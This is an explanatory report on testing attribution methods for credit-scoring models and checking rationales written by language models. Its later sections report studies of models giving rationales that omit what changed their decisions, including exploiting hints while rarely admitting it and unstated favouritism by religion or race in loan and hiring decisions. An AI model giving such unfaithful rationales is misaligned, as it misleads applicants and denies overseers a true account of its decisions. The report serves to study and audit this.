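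Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the contributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether they identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data but also failed in many cases. The experiments included no tree ensembles, so the results may not carry over fully to the many credit models of that type.

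Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find out whether paying down to 70% would help, the officer can enter 70% and look at the score. Checking whether any change within a range would affect the score takes more queries. If each random query has at least a probability q of revealing an effect, the chance that n queries all miss it is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance of finding it. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. In one of their examples, with ten features, a 90% chance of finding an effect takes about 20,000 queries.

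### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One recalled a loan denial in which one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one.

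Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position in both. If two top-five lists have four features in common, and two of those are in the same position in both lists, feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0.4.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, possibly because rankings of more features can differ in more ways. Sampling error doesn't explain these results,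 because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, and on COMPAS they calculated the SHAP values from all 128 combinations of features.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each follows from different assumptions. In the loan example, SHAP gives 0.05 and 0.09, while LIME with very steep weights gives 0.08 and 0.12, and each result is correct under its method's assumptions. But a lender that has to give an applicant one list of reasons still has to choose. It can decide what the applicant needs to know and then check which list provides that.

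Practitioners seem to choose between explanations on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and data scientists to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and say which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input, a simpler method, in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, so it would tend to hide a model's reliance on something unexpected.

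The paper also reports that in 86% of responses, participants either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. That figure appears to come from the 14 participants who had faced the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five described no method, and two tried to measure how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour (its fidelity).

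Comparing methods is still a quick test. If two methods give a leading feature opposite signs, the deployer should query the model before giving anyone that feature as a reason. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods can have the same flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP, for instance, both rely on the model's outputs for artificial cases. Developers can also make agreement part of a model's training objective, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, and agreement would then partly reflect that objective.

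### Repeating the calculation

The same method can also give different explanations for the same case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case with the same model, using a new sample of 100 reference cases each time, a sample size common in the SHAP library's tutorials. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and ten features, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On German Credit, by contrast, each applicant's usual leading feature came first in about 96–97% of runs.

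When several contributions are about the same size, a small change in any of them can alter their order. Some measures of stability are misleading for this reason. Hwang and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between the contributions and found almost no runs that differed by more than their benchmark. But the top three features, which a loan officer would read out, often changed. Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the prediction was confident.

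A common way to get more consistent results is to replace the reference data with a few dozen or a hundred typical cases, found by a clustering method called k-means. Repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full reference data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The typical cases form a different reference, so the software was consistently calculating something slightly different.

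These results are for versions of SHAP that estimate contributions by sampling. TreeSHAP should be more stable, although its results can still change with the background data.

A provider may quote much more reassuring figures for global importance. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) ranked features in 30 random subsamples of 200 cases each and measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning they were identical. Agreement was 0.99 for a tree ensemble but only about 0.5 for two neural networks. Because the models used different SHAP estimators, it isn't clear how much of the gap came from the models.

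Evidence is mixed on how stable feature rankings in credit models are over time. *CredWise* (2026) found a correlation of 0.996 between the global rankings for 2017 and 2018, even though the distribution of some inputs had shifted. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found larger changes, with income and employment status becoming more important during economic downturns. But much of the variation in individual explanations cancels out in a global ranking, so many applicants' main reasons could change from one run to the next even with a correlation of 0.996.

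A deployer can test this by explaining a sample of its own cases several times and counting how often the leading reason changes. One run by Hwang and colleagues on 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or about ten seconds per case. Repeating every explanation five times may take too much computing time, but doing so for one disputed decision would take less than a minute. If the top two reasons keep swapping places, staff should treat them as equally important.

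The deployer should also repeat the calculation with different reference populations, to see how much the attributions depend on which population the case is compared with. Variation between samples from the same population, by contrast, is noise that a larger sample should reduce.

Retraining the model tests whether equally good models produce the same attributions. Algeffari and colleagues decided in advance that the top five features of their three best models should have a Jaccard similarity (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) of at least 0.60. Two lists pass if they share four features (4/6, or 0.67) but fail if they share only three (3/7, or 0.43). The cut-off is a judgement call, as the researchers say, but setting it in advance prevents a provider from choosing one that its model happens to pass.

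None of these tests can show that an explanation is faithful. If the software attaches the contributions to the wrong column names, it will make the same mistake in every run.

### Removing inputs and re-querying the model

The ICO suggests making fidelity the main goal when choosing a tool to explain an opaque model. The usual test of fidelity is to remove inputs and compare the change in the model's output with the change the explanation implied. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that different versions of this test can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

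One version, called infidelity, removes various sets of inputs and averages the squared error in the predicted changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Lower values are better. The table below applies the measure to two explanations of the loan decision. "Removing" a fact here means that the applicant no longer has it. The first explanation uses SHAP's contributions, 0.05 and 0.09. The second uses 0.08 and 0.12, the amounts by which the score falls when each fact is removed by itself.

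| Removed | Actual fall in score | SHAP's prediction | One-at-a-time prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Missed payment | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

If the test removes only one fact at a time, the second explanation has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.0009. If all three rows count equally, SHAP does better, with 0.0006 against 0.0012.

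Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests should be justified by the setting, including what the explanation is meant to show about the model. The first test is the relevant one for an officer advising the applicant on a single change, and SHAP does worse on it. The last row matters most for an auditor who wants to account for the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.18.

Two other common tests apply to explanations that simply highlight some of the inputs. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the model receives only the highlighted inputs, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the highlighted inputs are removed, so a large fall is good. These tests can conflict when two inputs carry similar information. Suppose the lender adds a third input, a court judgment for debt, and that the applicant has one, along with her missed payment and high utilisation.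 Her score is still 0.18, and the model gives these results:

| Highlighted fact | Score with only this fact | Score without this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| High utilisation | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The missed payment is the better explanation by sufficiency, because on its own it keeps the score higher. Utilisation is better by comprehensiveness, because removing the missed payment hardly changes the score while the court judgment remains. A deployer that ran only the comprehensiveness test might wrongly conclude that payment problems have little effect on the model's score. Removing related inputs together would show that the score depends on them.

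Removal tests, like the interventional version of SHAP, can also create cases unlike any in the training data, because they take out some inputs and leave others. A large change in the score may then show only that the model behaves oddly on such cases. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without the removed inputs, but Krishna and colleagues note that people who use these explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

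### Testing on a model with known answers

Nobody knows the true importance of each input in a complex credit model, so a deployer can't check the attributions directly. The deployer can instead ask the provider to run the same explanation software on a model simple enough that each input's importance can be worked out by hand.

The four-score loan model would work as a test case. With the applicant who has neither risk factor as the reference, SHAP should return 0.05 for utilisation and 0.09 for the missed payment. Several possible wrong results can be traced to their cause. If the software returns 0.55 and 1.11, it is explaining log-odds. If it returns 0.036 and 0.064, it is using the whole population as the reference. If it returns 0.045 and 0.055, it is using both the whole population as the reference and the conditional version of SHAP.

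The provider can also add an input that the model ignores, such as the length of the applicant's surname. This input's contribution should be zero under the interventional version. Any other figure suggests that the columns are mixed up or that the software is using a different version. Passing these checks shows that the software is set up correctly, but sampling error may still be large when the same software explains a model with hundreds of inputs.

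## Rationales written from another model's scores and attributions

A lender that has tested its attributions still can't send an applicant a letter that reads "missed payment +0.09; high utilisation +0.05". It has to turn the numbers into sentences, which it can choose from a fixed list or have a language model write. Either way, the scoring model doesn't write the text, so the lender can check the text against the score, the attributions and that model.

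### Reason codes

A reason code is a standard sentence that staff write in advance to stand for one input or a group of inputs. When the lender declines someone, software sorts the contributions that raised the risk and prints the sentences for the largest few. US lenders have long used such codes in letters to declined applicants, who have a legal right to specific reasons. The applicant in the worked example would read "recent missed payment" and then "high use of available credit".

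The same contributions always produce the same text, and a compliance team can review every possible sentence before applicants see any of them. But the reasons given depend on how the lender assigns codes to inputs. Suppose a larger model has separate inputs for the number of missed payments and how recent the last one was. Each contributes +0.04, and high utilisation contributes +0.05. Utilisation is the leading reason if each input has its own code, but if the two payment inputs share the code "payment history", their contributions total +0.08 and payment history comes first.

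A fixed sentence can also be false for a particular applicant. The code for income might read "income too low", because a low income usually raises the risk. But in a tree ensemble, an unusually high income could also make a positive contribution to the risk score, perhaps because the training data contained only a few such borrowers and several defaulted. The software would tell an applicant with a high income that her income is too low. The lender can prevent this by making the code depend on the input's value as well as its contribution.

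Codes usually list inputs one at a time, so the applicant wouldn't learn from the letter that 0.06 of her extra risk comes from having both risk factors together. A language model given the figures could write a sentence explaining this.

### How a language model narrates a prediction

The usual procedure has three steps, and some systems add a fourth:

1. Software runs the predictive model on the case and calculates the attributions.
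2. It puts the prediction, the input values and the attributions into a prompt, with a description of each input and instructions about length and audience.
3. The language model writes the text.
4. Other programs or language models check the draft and return it for revision.

Lukassen and colleagues used the first three steps to explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The predictive model's inputs were consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The prompt contained the forecast, the inputs, their SHAP values and the model's typical errors. In it, they asked for no more than six bullet points and 200 words, to help a lay reader understand why the model made the forecast and how much confidence to place in it.

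For one week in November 2009, the model forecast 175 kWh. The text, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave the three largest contributions correctly, including +24.0 for the week of the year. But the next bullet point described seasonal factors as raising the forecast "slightly", although they contributed the most. The text ended with advice to trust the forecast but allow a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh, 33 more than forecast. The 25 kWh was a typical error across the test weeks, so many weeks will have larger errors.

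A language model also needs a description of what the inputs mean. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that lets a developer supply readable names and descriptions for the inputs, the purpose of the model, and the reader's language and level of expertise. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average output with its output for the case being explained. In the loan example, this would mean telling an applicant with a risk of 0.18 that her risk was 0.08, which is the average. The researchers added a standing instruction that defines both terms and warns that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

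The sample text for a liver patient still went beyond the data. It described a high level of one enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use", but the model's only inputs were the patient's age, sex and blood results. A doctor who mistook the remark for a finding might put it in the patient's file.

### Pipelines that check the draft

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests whether further language models can catch such errors. It calls a narrative faithful if it matches the SHAP table, which is a narrower standard than matching what determined the model's output. A "narrator" writes and revises the text. An "evaluator" extracts the rank, sign and value that each draft gives for each input. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. Some versions add a "critic", which turns the mismatches into instructions for the narrator,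 and a "coherence agent", which suggests edits to improve the flow.

He and Martens ran the system on 100 cases from five datasets, one of them on credit risk. Every version started from the same drafts, which came from the worst of four runs by a DeepSeek model so as to leave room for improvement. Each draft covered the four inputs with the largest contributions. About 10% of the ranks in these drafts were wrong, 4% of the signs and 1% of the values. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one reported error changed as follows:

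| Who checks the draft | First draft | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Evaluator and language-model critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Evaluator, language-model critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The coherence agent undid much of the improvement. It would suggest grouping similar inputs, which changed their apparent order of importance, or reversing an input's effect to fit common sense. Narrators sometimes reversed effects unprompted. In a model that predicted exam results, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. These errors are especially harmful because they hide surprising contributions, which may be the first sign that a model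 has learned something odd.

The gap between 3 errors and 8 or 9 is less meaningful than it looks. The evaluator sometimes flagged a text that was arguably correct, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear. After reading the flagged narratives, He and Martens judged the three versions without a coherence agent to be comparable. They did not look for errors in the narratives the evaluator had not flagged, so the true number of errors could be higher than the table shows. Checking these by hand was impractical, and earlier research had found no such missed errors.

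The evaluator checks only ranks, signs and values. One narrative that passed, about a football team's chances of having the best player of the match, described the team's 22 fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline". The SHAP table contained the number of fouls but no explanation for them. The evaluator also accepts a missing value as correct, so a writer can avoid an error by replacing "22 fouls" with "many fouls".

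### One rationale, clause by clause

Suppose a language model receives the loan applicant's score, the threshold and the attributions, and writes: "Declined mainly because of a recent missed payment, which shows financial difficulty; lower card balances would not have been enough." An experienced loan officer might write much the same. The loan model's four outputs are enough to check the rationale.

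The statement "Declined mainly because of a recent missed payment" fits the attributions on the officer's screen, which compare the applicant with someone who has neither risk factor. It would be false if the comparison were with someone who had only a missed payment, and a reader can't tell from the wording which comparison it relies on.

The clause also treats the main contribution to the score as the main reason for the decision. The missed payment did more to raise the applicant's score, but the decline required both facts, because her risk would have been below 0.12 with either one alone. If we apply the Shapley rule to the decision, counting a decline as 1 and an approval as 0, each fact gets 0.5, so neither was the main reason.

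The phrase "which shows financial difficulty" gives a cause, but the model received only the fact that the applicant had missed a payment. She may have been short of money, or she may have changed banks and forgotten to move a direct debit. The language model supplied the cause from its general knowledge, and the lender would have to ask her whether it is right.

The claim *"Lower card balances would not have been enough"* is false. Without high utilisation, the model gives her a risk of 0.10, and the lender would have approved the loan. The language model may have subtracted utilisation's contribution from her score, the same mistake the officer made earlier. This is the most harmful of the three claims because it could discourage her from doing the one thing that would get her the loan.

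The whole rationale would probably pass a check like He and Martens', because the missed payment comes first, both facts count against the applicant, and neither has a wrong value.

The lender could instead write: "We estimated your risk of default at 18%, and our limit is 12%. You recently missed a payment and are using a large share of your available credit. Without the high card use, our estimate would have been 10% and we would have approved your application." Every figure here comes from the model or the lender's rule.

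### Errors to test for

The same approach works for other narratives. A deployer can break each text into separate claims and look for these errors:

| Error | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "Her high card use counted in her favour" | Compare with the sign of the contribution |
| Wrong rank | "High card use raised her score most" | Compare with the order of contributions for the stated reference |
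| Wrong value | "Her estimated risk is 8%" | Compare each number with the record |
| Omitted input | The text mentions only the missed payment | List the large contributions and look for each one |
| Invented cause | "She is in financial difficulty" | Look for the claim among the model's inputs |
| False claim about a change | "Paying down the card would not help" | Change the input and rerun the model |
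| Lost uncertainty | "She will default" | Compare with the score and its known errors |

Software can check signs, ranks and numbers fairly reliably. Omissions are harder to judge, because a short text has to leave something out. He and Martens' datasets had between 8 and 40 inputs. If a narrative covers only four of 40 inputs, the other 36 could together matter more than those four. The text could show this by including their combined contribution. Invented causes take the most work to find, since someone has to read the text and check where each claim came from.

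A narrative can match the attributions perfectly and still misdescribe the model, because any error in the attributions carries over into the narrative. If the software assigns contributions to the wrong columns, the language model will probably repeat the mistake in fluent prose. He and Martens explicitly assume that the SHAP values are faithful to the model. The deployer therefore has to test the attributions before testing the text.

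### Whether narratives improve judgments

An accurate narrative may still not help its reader. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with the electricity forecasts, using narratives from a process that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for writing quality in an earlier study. Language models, not people, made all the judgments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for all 60 test weeks, and the same two models then acted as readers with a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments:

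| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with mismatched text as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changes to three inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new forecast's error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from altered data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

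In each case, the judges without a narrative still saw the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values. None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The judges without a narrative had the same information in the first two experiments, yet their accuracy differed by 3.3 percentage points. That is more than the narrative appeared to change accuracy in either experiment. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, particularly in the experiment with five examples, where the estimate is very imprecise.

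In the mismatched-text control, some judges received a narrative written for a different week, to test whether any effect came from the narrative's content or just from having one. These judges were right 45.8% of the time, about the same as the others. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90, compared with 3.95 for judges with the correct narrative and 3.81 for those with none.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence whatever its content. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The increase from mismatched text fell just short of statistical significance, and the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of text doesn't prove that their effects were equal. It is still worrying that judges given an explanation of the wrong forecast were no less accurate than judges given the right explanation.

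The last experiment tested out-of-distribution cases. The researchers altered the past consumption figures for all 60 weeks. In the cold months they set the most recent week's consumption about 20% below the lowest on record, and in the warm months about 20% above the highest. They then reran the forecasting model, recalculated the SHAP values and had the language models write new narratives. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the altered cases as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

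The narratives described the SHAP values for the altered data as if nothing were wrong. Lukassen and colleagues had expected that a language model might notice the strange consumption figures, and they leave open why it didn't. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it included the predictive model's typical error on ordinary weeks but no instruction to check whether the inputs were unusual. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

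The narratives seem to have made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which slightly improved their accuracy on unaltered weeks, from 95.0% to 98.3%. The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate for altered cases fell from 55% without a narrative to 29% with one. GPT-4o's rate could fall only slightly, from 5% to 0.8%, because it detected so few altered cases even without a narrative. The main evidence that narratives hide unreliable predictions therefore comes from one language model's judgments of one household's electricity data.

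Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing, but they didn't test this. A loan officer may also have information that neither judge had, such as that a local employer has just closed.

### Whether people like the narratives

Studies with human readers have mostly asked for ratings, and their results are more favourable. Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate, on a five-point scale, how understandable they found explanations of the liver-disease model. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the SHAP chart alone, 2.64 with a generic ChatGPT text and 3.28 with the package's text. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, though they said they preferred short explanations. With only seven participants, these figures are rough, and even the laypeople's highest average was only slightly above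 the middle of the scale.

In a much larger study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people who rarely used such charts gained the most. Only 75 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were similar. An earlier study of 63 people, with texts by GPT-4o, also found increases in both ratings.

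However, the texts did more than explain the charts. The prompt required the language model to present the chart as a decision-support tool, support collaboration between people and AI, and include any accuracy improvements from the source studies. So readers of the text for the circuit boards read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the extra trust may have come from this kind of information, which a lender could provide in one sentence without explaining any particular decision.

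Truss and colleagues measured understanding with one statement, about whether participants understood how the model worked, and trust with another, about whether they trusted its prediction. Participants did not have to answer questions about the model or spot mistakes. The researchers found that the increase in trust was closely linked to the increase in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that the texts may have either helped people understand the charts or only created an illusion of understanding.

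Ratings can also rise because of how a system communicates. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Bae and colleagues, 2026), 33 people used two versions of a system that predicted cannabis intoxication. Both had the same kind of prediction model and charts, but one adapted its tone and level of detail to the user's facial expressions and messages. Participants rated that version higher for clarity and trust, although there was no evident reason for its predictions to be more accurate.

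An increase in trust improves decisions only if people come to trust the right predictions. If officers trust every prediction more, they will accept more of the model's correct recommendations and more of its mistakes, and the net effect depends on how common each is and how much each matters. Perceived understanding can also increase without people understanding the model any better. An officer who read that lower card balances would not have been enough might report that she understood the decision better, and then give the applicant the wrong advice. To find out whether the text had helped, the lender would have to ask the officer what the model would do if the applicant paid down her card, and compare the officer's answer with the model's 0.10.

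## Rationales a language model gives for its own decision

Some deployers have a language model make the whole decision and then give its reasons. An employer might use one to choose which job applicants to interview, or an insurer might use one to approve or refuse claims. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model, which reads the applicant's file and returns: "Decline. The applicant recently missed a payment and uses most of her available credit."

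The rationale is worded much as before, but the lender no longer has a separate model's score and attributions to check it against. The file may also contain the applicant's name, a covering letter and a branch manager's comments, any of which could have affected the decision. Researchers call this kind of rationale a self-explanation.

### Reasoning text, summaries and later explanations

The text that the officer reads may come from different stages of the process, and each stage can lose information.

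Many recent models write reasoning text, often called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This text then becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the decision. But the model also does a great deal of computation to produce each word, and the text doesn't record that computation.

The answer itself may include a few sentences of reasons, which can leave out things that the reasoning text mentioned. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), 12 models answered multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched each response for words associated with the hint:

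| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained these words, but its reasoning text did 93% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the reasoning text in 19.6% of cases. The true gap may be smaller, because the keywords included "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long reasoning text for unrelated reasons. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, and Young considers the net effect uncertain.

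A deployer often can't read the reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that customers can get only a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning at all by default. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't verify this without the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company doesn't expose the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request.

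Finally, the officer may ask the model to explain a decision it has already made, in which case the explanation cannot have affected the decision. If the software gives the model the file and the verdict but not the earlier reasoning text, the model has to work out why someone might have declined this applicant, much as a different model would.

### Why a fluent account may not give the cause

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates from all the text so far. It produces the sentence about the missed payment the same way it produced the word "decline". Nothing in this process checks the sentence against the computation that led to the decision. The sentence may be probable simply because lenders often give that reason.

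Training doesn't necessarily make a model's rationales faithful. Agarwal and colleagues argued that it teaches models what a convincing reason sounds like. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and Young points out that these rewards don't directly push the model to keep its reasoning text faithful.

Even a model trained to report its own workings would have trouble describing them in sentences. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's computation is spread across the network and runs in parallel, which may limit how well step-by-step text can represent it. If fifty details in the file each slightly affected the decision, a two-sentence rationale would have to leave out nearly all of them.

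Researchers often overlook these problems. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### The cue test

Nobody can read off from the model which parts of the file led to the verdict, but the lender can change one part and see what happens. Suppose it wants to know whether branch managers' comments influence the model. It could run this test:

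1. Have the model decide 200 past applications with no comment in the file.
2. Add the sentence "The branch manager has doubts about this applicant" to every file, change nothing else, and run the model again.
3. Pick out the applications on which the decision changed.
4. Read the new rationales for those applications and count how many cite the comment.

Suppose the comment changes 40 of the 200 decisions, and 10 of those 40 rationales give the comment as a reason. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 160 applications don't count towards the rate, because the comment made no visible difference to them. In the remaining 30 of those 40 cases, or 15% of all applications, the decision changed but the rationale gave other reasons.

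With only 40 changed decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 14% to 40%. The calculation also assumes that the comment caused every change. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the lender should run the unaltered files twice to see how many decisions change with no change to the input. If 12 of the 40 would have changed anyway, and none of the 10 admissions were among those 12, the rate for the other 28 is 36%.

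The lender also needs a rule for what counts as an admission. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count a rationale that merely repeats a detail from the file, but does count one that dismisses the detail as "not a factor". Counting a dismissal is generous, because the rationale is false if the dismissed comment changed the decision, though it does at least tell the reader that the comment was there. The choice of rule can matter a lot. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

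### What the test misses

The lender can test only the cues it thinks of. It might test managers' comments and never discover that the model favours applicants who write formally. The test also misses influences too weak to change a decision. The comment might have made the model less favourable to all 200 applicants, but changed the outcome only for the 40 near the borderline.

A high acknowledgement rate doesn't show that the rest of the rationale is faithful. A model's rationales could mention the manager's comment every time and still include other reasons that didn't affect the decision.

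Researchers disagree about what a low rate shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove an account unfaithful, because no step-by-step account could include everything in the model's computation. This is a fair objection to calling every omission false, but it is less reassuring for the lender, whose test selects cases in which the comment changed the outcome. An account that omits the comment in those cases leaves out something that matters to the applicant, even if every sentence in it is true.

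The test may also become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test relies on models being swayed by planted cues, which is becoming less common. If the comment changed only two decisions out of 200, the lender would learn that the comment hardly matters, but almost nothing about the rationales. The paper also quotes the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card, in which Anthropic says it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

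### Acknowledgement rates from 2023 to 2026

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is an influential early study of the rationales models give for their answers. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, it compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. In some prompts, for example, a supposed expert suggested an answer. In others, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the features.

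Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When models learned to exploit hints more often through reinforcement learning, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

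Reasoning text that failed to mention the hint was also longer than text that mentioned it, so length and apparent care don't indicate that an account is complete. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests whether a model that reasons for longer shows less cognitive bias, and describes its results as agreeing with the sceptical findings about reasoning text.

In *Lie to Me*, Young gave 12 open-weight models the same six kinds of hint. How often a model acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged a hint that appealed to their own previous answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for one that appealed to an expert's opinion.

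DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's high rate would be of little use to a deployer who sees only the answer. In Young's keyword study, 92.5% of the model's hint-influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning text but not in the answer. The two studies used different methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the model seems to mention most hints in text that many products would hide.

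A model's overall acknowledgment rate can also hide large differences between cues. Young cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a lender can't assume that a model with a good published rate will mention a branch manager's comment. The lender has to test the model on comments like those in its own files.

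### Protected characteristics in hiring and lending

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unacknowledged influences in realistic decisions. They had seven language models decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. A separate language model proposed characteristics that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without. The researchers reported an unacknowledged influence if the characteristic changed decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

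In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The models usually did not cite these characteristics in their rationales. In lending, five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 2.8 points, three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured those who wrote formally.

Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each rationale is reasonable by itself, and a loan officer would see only one of them, so the influence of religion could go unnoticed. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but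 it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Models cited characteristics in many other cases. Grok 4.1 Fast did so particularly often, mentioning one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in lending it sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and a reader can't tell from that phrase whether the details were in fact irrelevant.

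To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain characteristics. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model had been told to state openly. Its results on the real models are less certain, because about a third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and because changing a name can also change what a reader assumes about someone's background. The loan applications were synthetic, and the seven models are no longer the newest.

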